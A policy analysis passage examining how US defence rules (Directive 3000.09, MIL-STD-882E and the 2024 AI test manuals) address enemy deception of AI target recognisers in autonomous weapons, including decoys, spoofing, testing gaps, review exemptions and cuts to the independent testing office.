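Directive 3000.09 covers enemy deception much more directly than MIL-STD-882E does. It names spoofing and decoys as causes of failure and requires tests against an enemy who adapts. But it does not describe the enemy that testers should assume, set a maximum error rate or prescribe a test method. It also exempts many weapons with learned target recognisers from the review in which senior officials check the evidence.

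### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover a surveillance drone that uses the same recogniser as an attack drone, even if commanders order strikes on whatever the surveillance drone reports.

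The Department of Defense's directive requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapons it covers will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Russian troops who repaint their trucks fit that description well. But "realistic and practicable" is open to interpretation. A program manager who has read RAND's study could decide that printed patterns are impractical against a high-flying drone and test only nets and paint. Another could point to the umbrella that made consumer drones crash and insist on testing printed patterns too. Both could reasonably claim to have followed the directive.

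Designers must also match a weapon's safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Someone who paints a bus to attract an attack arguably interferes with the drone's operation without touching its computer. The Department of Defense used a narrower phrase in its original 2012 directive, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which suggests hijacking rather than deception.

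The most specific requirement, in paragraph 2.9.b.(4), is that the military services and other organisations that develop weapons with AI must use "robust AI", so that the weapon is resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The glossary does not define "resilient". A drone might count as resilient because its recogniser labels a painted bus correctly, because data from a second sensor overrides a wrong label, or because the drone aborts its attack and flies home. The paragraph also doesn't specify how often these responses must work.

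The testing rules in Section 3 require testers to confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the standard for robustness depends on each weapon's specification. A drone's requirements might limit false reports to 1 per cent when an enemy can put any printed pattern on a vehicle's roof, which would make the test very demanding. But if the requirements mention only fog, rain and dust, a recogniser could pass even though a simple pattern fools it. The people who write the requirements therefore largely decide how much deception the tests cover, and they usually belong to the service that wants the weapon.

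### What counts as a failure

The glossary defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended. Its examples of causes include jamming, "spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions". Under this definition, engineers don't have to argue about whether harm that an enemy arranged is "unintentional", as they do under MIL-STD-882E. A missed target also counts as a failure.

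The duty to minimise failures is narrower than the definition. According to the glossary, it means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sensibly does not require eliminating risk by never attacking, but the glossary does not give a number for "acceptable" or specify who chooses it. Missed targets matter only if they affect the mission objectives. If those objectives are vague, a program could satisfy the duty by making its recogniser very cautious, even if it then overlooks half the enemy's vehicles.

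An attack on a decoy is a borderline case of unintended engagement. It looks unintended because a commander who sends a drone to destroy tanks does not intend to attack an inflatable one. But an operator who selects the inflatable tank on a screen arguably does intend to hit that object and is wrong only about what it is. That argument is weaker for an autonomous weapon, because no person chose the object.

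| Event | Mishap under MIL-STD-882E? | Failure under the directive? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks a painted bus | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes | Yes |
| Drone misses a troop carrier | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Missile hits an inflatable tank | Probably not | Yes | Arguably |

### What the reviewers check

Senior review happens twice. Before formal development, the approvers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, therefore does not vote on fielding, but it and the Pentagon's independent testing office both belong to the working group that supports the reviewers.

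The fictional troop-carrier drone would need both approvals. Before development, the officials must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". They must also verify that plans exist for testing it under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions", to a standard that suits the possible consequences. There may be no trained recogniser yet, so they can check little more than a plan. A plan to give a red team a full copy of the model would satisfy this requirement, but so might a plan to test the drone against camouflage nets for one afternoon.

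Before fielding, the officials must verify that the tests "assess" the drone's performance under such conditions, but the directive does not set a required result. The officials can refuse a drone that does badly, and presumably would if they learned that painted buses fool it half the time. If the tests find no pattern that fools the drone, the result is harder to judge, because the directive does not set how hard testers must search for one.

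The officials must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", though the directive sets no deadline for identifying them. Zebra stripes on trucks would be such a change. But a one-way attack drone without a radio link sends nothing back, so its owners would have to learn about the stripes from reconnaissance, captured vehicles or news photographs.

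Two provisions deal with the cycle of repainting and retraining. All weapons with AI must undergo tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapons' "autonomy algorithms" using new data. For those that go through senior review, tests must also have shown that reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. The directive does not define "rapidly" or "timely", and a week could be too slow against an enemy who repaints overnight. After a weapon's initial operational testing, developers must test further changes to confirm that the changes have not weakened "critical safety features". The directive does not list those features, so a weapons program would have to decide whether telling buses from troop carriers is one of them.

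The reviewers may well expect more than the text requires. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether reviewers have ever demanded a red team or rejected a weapon because a decoy fooled it.

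### Definitions and standards in other documents

The Department of Defense refers designers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety and to DoDI 8500.01 for cybersecurity. Neither helps much with a bus painted to fool the targeting system, since MIL-STD-882E doesn't require a threat model and DoDI 8500.01 is mainly about protecting the computer.

The directive cites MIL-STD-882E in its general policy and in its list of the services' duties, but not in either of the two lists of what senior reviewers must verify. Both lists mention system safety and cite DoDI 8500.01, and the fielding list also cites two documents on technology protection and military requirements. Neither list expressly requires reviewers to look at the hazard log or the level-of-rigor results, though a careful reviewer would surely ask for the hazard analysis anyway.

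The glossary also refers readers to another document, the department's 2022 *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, for the definition of "robust AI." The department could therefore change the term's meaning by revising the Pathway, without amending the directive. However, paragraph 2.9.b.(4) states the purpose as resilience against attacks and spoofing, so a program could not reasonably treat robustness as only a matter of bad weather.

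The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons, which do not cover the recogniser because it is an AI element. For AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must jointly write testable requirements for carrying out the Pathway and the department's AI ethical principles. One of those principles is that AI should be reliable, with its safety and effectiveness tested within "explicit, well-defined uses". The scope of testing therefore depends largely on whoever defines the use. A use such as "finding troop carriers on roads" is well defined but does not mention an enemy trying to prevent it.

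*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials admitted that programs do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely, citing an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed projects that included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a much weaker source, reports that nearly half of the department's responsible AI implementation plan is unfinished. Even if that is right, the unfinished part may have nothing to do with robustness.

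Paragraph 2.3.b is the closest the directive comes to an error limit. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no thresholds, sets no deadline for them and does not require anyone to publish them. Because the paragraph lists them among research priorities, an official could read it as a call to study thresholds rather than set them. The text does not show whether the office has set any. A threshold would be of little use against deception unless it specified an attacker, because a system with a low average error can still have a high worst-case error.

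### Weapons that skip senior review

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how the military intends to use it, not on how easily an enemy can fool it. The same recogniser could face very different scrutiny in different weapons.

| How the weapon works | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone searches a road for any troop carrier and attacks it | Yes |
| A drone attacks one troop carrier that an operator picked on a screen | No |
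| A missile finds its target after launch, within a group of vehicles that an operator picked | No, if procedures make it likely that only those vehicles will be in view |
| A ship's guns engage incoming drones automatically while an operator supervises | No |

A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group." Under the glossary, this can be a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not a general class or a particular model of tank. An operator who selects "troop carriers on this road" rather than "those six troop carriers" has therefore not selected a specific group.

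The exemption for missiles that find their targets after launch looks especially vulnerable to deception. Once switched on, the missile's seeker searches a limited area called the acquisition basket. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the basket contains only the targets they selected. An enemy who expects an attack can put decoys in that area or drive a painted bus through it. The recogniser then has to choose among objects that no operator selected, and no senior official has reviewed how well it does this.

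Air defence is exempt if an operator supervises the weapon, it targets objects and not people, and it is protecting a base, ship or vehicle against an urgent or massed attack. The exemption makes good practical sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But in Ukraine, decoys have worked best against these weapons. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably qualify too. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences and the protection of uncrewed vehicles.

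Some exempt weapons could select their own targets if the military let them. Just Security reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission themselves. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. The directive guards against commanders quietly dropping that rule in wartime by requiring senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside the exempt categories.

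A weapon exempt from senior review must still be tested. The duty to build resilience against spoofing and the rules on testing against adaptive adversaries both cover semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition process a program uses. Department rules should also require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the service that wants an exempt weapon may be the main judge of whether the evidence is good enough.

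That arrangement is easier to defend when an operator has a clear view of the target and time to think. An operator who can see rows of passengers in what the recogniser has labelled a "troop carrier" will not attack it. The operator is much less help when the recogniser fails to detect something, or when the missile selects its final target out of the operator's sight.

### Urgent waivers and new countermeasures

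In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. Any one of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, can request the waiver. In 2012, the Department of Defense listed three officials joined by "and", which suggests they had to ask together. The 2012 waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The current waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy.

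A waiver removes the approvals and the reviewers' checks, but the services must still test the weapon and make it resilient. The clause does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. A waiver is most likely to matter during a war, when commanders are short of weapons and the enemy has the strongest reason to use deception.

Approval can also lapse when enemy methods change. Since 2023, a modified version of an approved weapon has had to pass both reviews again, one before formal development and one before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" fall outside what the officials originally approved.

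This rule applies to modified versions, so senior officials would not have to review an unchanged drone again just because an enemy began painting buses with a pattern that attracts attacks. The service that owns the drone should notice the change through its monitoring and decide whether the drone needs more tests.

Retraining the recogniser on the painted buses would produce a modified version, which might need a new review depending on how broadly officials had worded the original approval. If they had approved the drone for use against "camouflage and decoys", the approval would cover almost any new disguise. If they had listed only the disguises that testers tried, each new one could require two more reviews. Because it would need to retrain quickly in a war, the department has a strong reason to word its approvals broadly, but a broad approval is more likely to cover disguises that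 nobody has tested.

### What the 2023 revision changed

Much of the language on enemy interference is older than today's target recognisers. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", listed spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and required tests to take account of possible enemy actions. A 2017 amendment changed the cybersecurity reference. The references to MIL-STD-882E, "robust AI", rapid reprogramming and new countermeasures came in 2023.

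The 2012 text said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more honest, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The department also dropped a 2012 rule that required designers of uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that a broken radio link would not lead a weapon to choose new targets itself. The 2023 text still largely covers the risk that an enemy could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one by jamming it. If the military intends a drone to select its own targets when it loses its link, the drone has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior review.

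Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change", and the outlet reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. One aim was to end confusion within the department, where, according to Lawfare, some leaders had treated the old review as a de facto barrier to such weapons. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, partly because of a flowchart that helps officials work out whether a weapon needs review. The update did make substantial additions on enemy deception, including a specific duty for program managers to make AI resist spoofing, which the 2012 version lacked.

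### The 2026 revision and the defence bill

The update that the White House ordered on 5 June 2026 was due in early September, with yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, although the department could have issued an update without releasing it.

The update might adopt the order's definition of robustness, which is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The present directive ties robustness to design requirements. The order's definition could make it stricter, because the recogniser would also have to cope with disguises that its designers had not listed. However, the definition does not mention an enemy or specify the level of performance.

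The order also requires the government to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. Nobody could meet this requirement if they took it literally, because an enemy may be able to degrade such a system with paint. The order names contract clauses as one means of compliance, so its drafters were probably thinking of suppliers who switch off their software, and perhaps of hackers.

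Some in Congress fear that the update will weaken testing, since the order also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego's office (2026) published his questions to the Pentagon about the revision, including whether it had assessed "adversarial efforts to deliberately cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents" in order to threaten US access to foreign bases. This resembles the painted bus, but with a political motive. An enemy that tricks a US drone into killing civilians in an allied country might get US forces expelled.

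He had received no reply when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared. A defence official told the news site that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text does not support this, because its definition of an autonomous weapon requires no such operator. Horowitz was less worried about the revision and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Commanders don't want to use weapons that don't work, but that incentive is weaker when nobody has tested for the failure.

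Congress may put parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included the existing review process in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries and are sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The wording is almost identical to Section 3 of the directive, and the main effect would be to give that office responsibility for the result. The Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The provisions the Association describes do not include a threat model or an error limit.

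Two other proposals could produce better evidence. The committee wants weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection, and a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use the weapons' records to work out whether a pattern, a decoy or an outdated map led to a bad strike. A drone that explodes on impact would have to transmit its records beforehand, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming it. The repository would probably record many more wrongful attacks than missed targets, since missed targets are much harder to notice.

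The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since called the bill "almost done", but in early December it was unclear whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons had survived the negotiations.

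## Do the Pentagon's test rules fill the gap?

The Pentagon's test rules fill part of the gap. They require testers to try to deceive AI-enabled weapons in live-fire tests, which is more specific than anything in MIL-STD-882E or Directive 3000.09. But they don't specify how hard testers must try, how many trials they need or how often a weapon may fail. The office that oversees this testing has also lost most of its civilian staff.

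### What the AI test manual requires

US weapons go through several kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while the system is still being designed and built. In operational testing, trained troops use it under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing checks whether a system survives enemy attacks and whether its own weapons destroy their targets.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of systems with AI. It is unclear whether the department has since amended or replaced it, but a related manual from February 2026 still treats both kinds of testing as requirements. Manual 5000.101 binds the armed services, but the director of operational test and evaluation can approve exceptions for weapons on that office's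 oversight list.

The rules on data would have helped with the Air Force recogniser that failed on images from a second sensor. Testers must use an independent set of images that is withheld from the developers and does not overlap with earlier sets. The set must include "out-of-distribution samples", meaning examples unlike the training data. For the fictional drone that targets troop carriers, these could be buses in snow or buses seen from directly overhead.

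The manual does not specify how many unfamiliar images the set needs or how unfamiliar they must be. It also does not require a separate score for them, so a good average could hide a few bad results in snow.

Each program's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the system finds). Using several measures is an improvement. For example, a recogniser that finds all ten targets among 10,000 objects, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, has 99 per cent accuracy and perfect recall but only about 9 per cent precision. But these measures are averages, so they give little information about worst-case error.

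The clearest requirement concerning an enemy is in the live-fire rules. Live-fire tests "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning corrupts the data used to build or test a model. Painting a bus to fool a model would be evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to "manipulate or deceive AI systems" so that they produce inaccurate results or fail to perform their function. Zebra stripes, tyres and printed patterns would all qualify, whether or not anyone used a model to design them.

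The rules for testing the model by itself are weaker. These tests "may" include measuring its performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks". Another paragraph says testing "will involve" scientific methods of evaluating AI models, but lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" only as an example of what to evaluate. A program could therefore test its recogniser only on ordinary images and not try to deceive it until the live-fire test.

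That would be a poor way to look for weaknesses. Live trials are expensive, while a computer can try thousands of patterns in search of one that works. Without that search, testers can take into the field only the disguises they think of. The manual suggests "fuzz testing", which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, but random inputs can be harmless even to a system that chosen ones would fool, as most random arrangements of radar reflectors were.

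The program manager must give the test team access to the trained model and relevant data. That should be enough for a white-box attack, but the Department of Defense does not require the team to attempt one.

The AI manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department plans to add them when test methods mature. Most target recognisers learn from labelled images, so the manual covers them. But a drone might also use reinforcement learning to decide how to approach a target, or a generative model to describe what its camera sees. The general test rules would still apply to those parts, but the AI manual would not.

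### Which mistakes live-fire tests would catch

For the details of live-fire testing, the AI manual refers testers to the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). This companion manual requires planners to consider how enemy countermeasures reduce a weapon's effect. Test plans must also cover "signature management", which means controlling how a vehicle appears to sensors. If camouflage hides a troop carrier from the drone, the test should record that as a failure, even though it probably isn't a mishap under MIL-STD-882E.

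These rules apply less clearly to an attack on a painted bus. Testers must evaluate collateral damage, but that usually means harm to people or things near the intended target, and here the drone has aimed at the bus itself. The AI manual also requires operational testers to consider system safety, but its example is harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", which leaves out the passengers. Testers must also measure how often a system performs "unintended tasks", and they could record the attack there.

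Live-fire testing may therefore be better at finding missed targets, while hazard analysis concentrates on wrongful attacks. Combining the results would give a program much more information than either method provides alone.

The mission-based risk assessment is the closest thing to a threat model in these rules. The test team must use intelligence about the enemy to describe attack scenarios and recommend tests, and must update the assessment as the threat changes. A good assessment could include an enemy who trains a substitute recogniser and covers buses with patterns designed against it. But the Department of Defense does not require the team to state how much that enemy knows about the model being tested.

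Operational testers must also represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". The word "validated" could be a problem, because intelligence analysts may find it hard to validate a trick, such as a new paint scheme, that no enemy has used. A cautious team might then test only tricks that enemies have already used.

### Binding rules and advice in other documents

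The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February, is binding but deals mainly with hacking. Planning teams must use its table of possible weak points. The table's AI entry lists poisoned data, altered analytics, theft of the model and "other attacks" for them to consider, but does not name evasion.

The manual defines a cyberspace threat as one that does harm through an information system by means such as unauthorised access, altered information or denial of service. Paint on a bus uses none of these means, so a cyber team could reasonably leave it to someone else, even though a painted bus could count as one of the "other attacks".

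Some of the cyber manual's safeguards would be useful in evasion tests. The manual requires testers to be independent of the developers and forbids them from leaving out a component because they know it will fail. If the second rule also covered deception, it would bar a program from dropping printed patterns from the final test because they had fooled the system in an earlier one.

Two guidebooks from 2025 offer more practical help, but programs do not have to follow them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason is that small changes in the input can alter the output, the weakness that adversarial examples exploit. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use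 mathematics to verify how a system behaves. It leaves a detailed account of testers' role in safety engineering to a later edition.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) deals with deception at more length. It warns that "small but clever adversarial changes" can easily fool machine-learning components, and that there may be no human operator to notice. It recommends including adversarial attacks in test cases and regularly updating the test data as threats change. It also suggests that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service.

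This guidebook says there are "few proven T&E techniques" for dealing with these vulnerabilities. It also warns that companies may withhold important data from government testers by calling it proprietary, which could undermine the access that the AI manual requires. It does not cover software that only advises people, such as a recogniser that draws boxes on an operator's screen.

The autonomy guidebook also describes a trial of STPA, the method from which STPA-Sec developed. A team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety processes but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. This is stronger evidence for the method than a demonstration on paper, because the mandatory processes had missed these issues. But a second review by any group of experts might have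 found some of them, and the findings that the Department of Defense describes concern flight control and handovers between human and machine, not enemy deception.

| Document | Status | What it contributes on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual on AI testing | Binding | Evasion in live-fire tests; unfamiliar images in the independent data; attacks on the model alone are optional |
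| Department of Defense manual on survivability and lethality | Binding | Enemy countermeasures and attack scenarios |
| Department of War manual on cyber testing | Binding | Programs must consider poisoning, model theft and "other attacks" |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Warning about small input changes; formal methods |
| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | Adversarial test cases; red teams after fielding |

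### What each program still decides for itself

A stricter rule on evasion could resemble the rules for other kinds of attack. When testers attack a weapon's computers, the survivability manual requires their plan to state what access they start with and their report to give the "time on keyboard" for each attempt, including failed ones. For jamming, testers report how strong the jamming signal must be, relative to the real one, before it has an effect. The Department of Defense can use these figures to estimate how much work an enemy would have to do.

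There is no such requirement for tests that try to fool a target recogniser. A comparable report might state that a team with a full copy of the model spent four weeks on the problem, tried 10,000 designs that would fit on a bus roof, and printed the best 20. If the report states only that the recogniser passed its evasion test, readers cannot tell whether the recogniser was hard to fool or the testers gave up early.

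The manuals set no minimum number of trials either, although operational testers must define what makes a test adequate. A handful of successes proves little. Suppose the drone flies past a bus with a particular pattern five times and never attacks it. If the flights are independent, a drone that attacks 45 per cent of the time would still pass about one in 20 of these five-flight tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers would need 59 flights without an attack. Even then, the estimate would apply only to that pattern in those conditions, not to the next pattern the enemy tries.

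Simulation can provide many more trials, and the manuals allow it once officials have checked and accredited the simulator. To test evasion, the simulator would have to reproduce how a pattern changes when it is printed and captured on camera. RAND's patterns worked far better in digital tests than in print, so an inaccurate simulator could make a recogniser look much weaker than it is. It could also miss a disguise that works only in real light.

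Pass marks come from each program's own requirements. A recogniser could fail half its evasion trials without violating the AI manual, as long as the testers reported the failures. Officials could then reject the weapon, but the manual would not require them to.

The Pentagon can reasonably decline to set a single pass mark for every weapon, since a missile used against warships in open sea can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a drone over a town. Its failure to require a record of the attacker's effort is harder to justify, because every program could provide one and the right pass mark depends on that effort.

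Test results are also not guaranteed to reach the hazard log. The Department of Defense requires a plan for evaluating the safety of critical AI functions and has testers seek access to the developer's safety documents. But the AI manual does not require anyone to log a successful deception as a hazard or to revise the risk rating. Cyber testers must record the weaknesses they find in a deficiency database, which is separate from the hazard log.

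A conscientious safety engineer would read the test report and update the log anyway. If nobody does, the official who accepts the risk to bus passengers could rely on an estimate of one wrongful strike in 2,000 flights even though testers have found a spoofing pattern that works on almost every flight.

### Who checks the tests

The armed services' own test organisations carry out operational tests. The outside check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983. It approves the test plans for weapons on its oversight list and reports to Congress each year. It also wrote the AI manual, which leaves so much to each program that much depends on an outside expert who can read a plan and object if it tests too little, for example by using only three painted buses.

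On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate any work that was redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, GAO found that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards.

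The office lost 96 positions, which explains reports of "nearly 100" lost posts, but 20 of the original positions were already vacant. The number of civilians working there therefore fell by about 76, or roughly 70 per cent. Another reported figure, 94 staff before the cuts, matches neither of GAO's totals and may come from a different date or way of counting. GAO's numbers are the better guide because its auditors examined the office's staffing data and judged the data reliable enough for this purpose.

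The oversight list shrank too. The office has removed 90 of the 173 programs listed in May 2025, leaving 83 for 30 civilians, or almost three each, compared with fewer than two each before. This is a rough measure of workload, since not every civilian reviews weapons and the office may have added programs. Some of the removals were harmless. Officials' reasons included cancellations, mergers and decisions that a program no longer needed oversight.

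Hegseth argued that the cuts would save $300 million a year and reduce "bureaucratic overhead". He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not help the department deploy weapons quickly. His argument has some merit. The services still have to test their weapons, and a slow review can keep a useful weapon from troops who need it. Recognisers also need frequent retraining, so a review that takes months could leave them months behind changes in the enemy's camouflage.

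But the order removed expertise as well as paperwork. Staff who assess weapons told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Breaking Defense reports gaps in electronic warfare expertise, one of the fields closest to sensor deception. These warnings come from people whose own office lost staff, and they describe a risk rather than a known failure. Still, GAO itself concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

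GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programs outside the major acquisition category. These include classified weapons and "middle tier" programs, which skip parts of the usual process to reach troops sooner. A cheap attack drone with a learned recogniser could easily fall into one of these groups. Its developers would still have to follow the AI manual, but perhaps nobody outside the service would check how seriously they had tried to fool the recogniser.

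Neither GAO's letter nor the Breaking Defense article names a weapon that testers have tried to deceive under the 2024 rules. The testing office's annual report is a natural place to look for one, although the department has good reason to classify any result that would show an enemy which disguises work. It is therefore still unconfirmed whether the evasion requirement has changed how any fielded target recogniser is tested.

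## Which evidence does neither regime require?

Neither MIL-STD-882E nor Directive 3000.09 requires a weapons program to measure how often an enemy who searches for a good disguise will fool its target recogniser. They also don't require most of the other evidence an official would need to judge that risk. The Pentagon's test rules add some of this evidence, but don't require a worst-case error either.

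### What each set of rules demands

The table covers ten kinds of evidence about deception and unfamiliar conditions. The items come from a judgement about what an approving official would want to see, not from an official checklist. "Required" means that the text obliges a program to produce the evidence. "Implied" means that a program would struggle to meet another duty honestly without it, or that the government can order it as an optional task. "Absent" means that a program could comply fully without producing it. The last column combines the department's two binding 2024 manuals, one on AI testing and one on survivability and lethality.

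| Evidence | MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 | Test rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model for the sensor path (what an attacker can put in front of the sensor, and what the attacker knows) | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Worst-case error under that threat model | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| False-engagement rate for each type of decoy | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Measured limits of the operating conditions | Absent | Implied | Required |
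| Rate at which the weapon detects that it has left those conditions | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Proof that one deception does not fool all the sensors | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| Operators' success at catching the recogniser's errors | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Link from each successful attack to an entry in the hazard log | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Pass mark | Implied | Implied | Implied |
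| Rule for reopening the analysis when a new countermeasure appears | Implied | Required for modified weapons | Required |

Worst-case error is the only item missing from all three columns. The only item marked "required" under either regime is evidence on new countermeasures, and that requirement applies only to modified weapons.

### Marks that are open to dispute

The Department of Defense directive arguably requires a threat model, though a single phrase could be enough. Its rule on modified weapons compares expected countermeasures with those in the original approval, so the original approval must have included some expectation about countermeasures. The AI test manual comes closer to requiring a full threat model, because live-fire testers must consider the "expanded attack surface" of a weapon's data, model and sensing capabilities, but they need not state how much the assumed enemy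 knows about the model.

The test rules are marked down on worst-case error, even though they require live-fire tests to include evasion, because a team can comply by trying a few disguises and reporting what happened. This gives an error rate for those disguises, but a better disguise might cause far more errors.

The directive's duty to minimise failures is hard to meet without counting how often the recogniser accepts a decoy, but one overall count for all types of decoy would be enough. If a recogniser rejects plain inflatable tanks but accepts heated ones, the overall count would hide a serious weakness that an enemy could find by trial and error.

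The strictest requirements in the Department of Defense's AI manual concern operating conditions. Testers must "define the operational space" and collect evidence of performance across all of it. Under MIL-STD-882E, safety engineers must consider the operating environment when they look for hazards, but they don't have to measure the conditions under which the recogniser stops working.

A weapon may also fail to detect that it has left those conditions. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the relevant environmental constraints must stop or seek an operator's input. A drone can't follow that rule in fog unless it can detect that the fog is too thick for its recogniser. The AI manual requires testers to "enable timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the model's input data. Neither document requires evidence of how often the detection works.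 Drift detection may also be too slow, because analysts can take weeks to notice a trend across a fleet, while a drone on its final approach has seconds.

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E is strongest on redundant sensors. One of its optional tasks, the system hazard analysis, covers "common cause failures". A heated decoy that fools both a camera and a thermal sensor would be one such failure. The AI manual has testers consider the combined outcomes of a weapon's models. Together with the evasion requirement, this suggests that testers should attack both sensors at once, although the manual contains no explicit instruction to do so.

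Calling evidence about operators "required" is probably generous. Testers must evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors", but a bus labelled "troop carrier" does not look like unexpected behaviour. A test could show that operators cope well when the screen freezes without checking whether they catch a confident wrong label. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to validate every safeguard they choose, including human ones, but an analysis on paper can be enough.

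The hazard log's mandatory fields do not include the cause of a hazard, although an optional task adds that field. Without it, snow on the lens and a pattern painted by an enemy can share one entry, "recogniser mislabels bus", and a later reader could not tell that one was an attack. The table entry is still "implied" because the results of required software safety tests must enter the risk process. If those tests included a deception that worked, someone should record it.

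All three sets of rules depend on a pass mark, but none of them provides one. Each hazard-log entry must contain a target risk, the level the program manager plans to reach, but an official can accept a higher one. The directive gives no number for its "acceptable levels", and the AI manual leaves metrics to each program.

The rules deal best with new countermeasures. The AI manual requires a program to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and to list the measures it will recheck because of the "rapidly changing threat environment". MIL-STD-882E also has engineers watch for changes after fielding. Its examples include new users, missions, hardware, software and mishap data. They don't include new enemy tactics, but the list is open-ended, so a careful program office could add them.

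### Two failures with almost the same score

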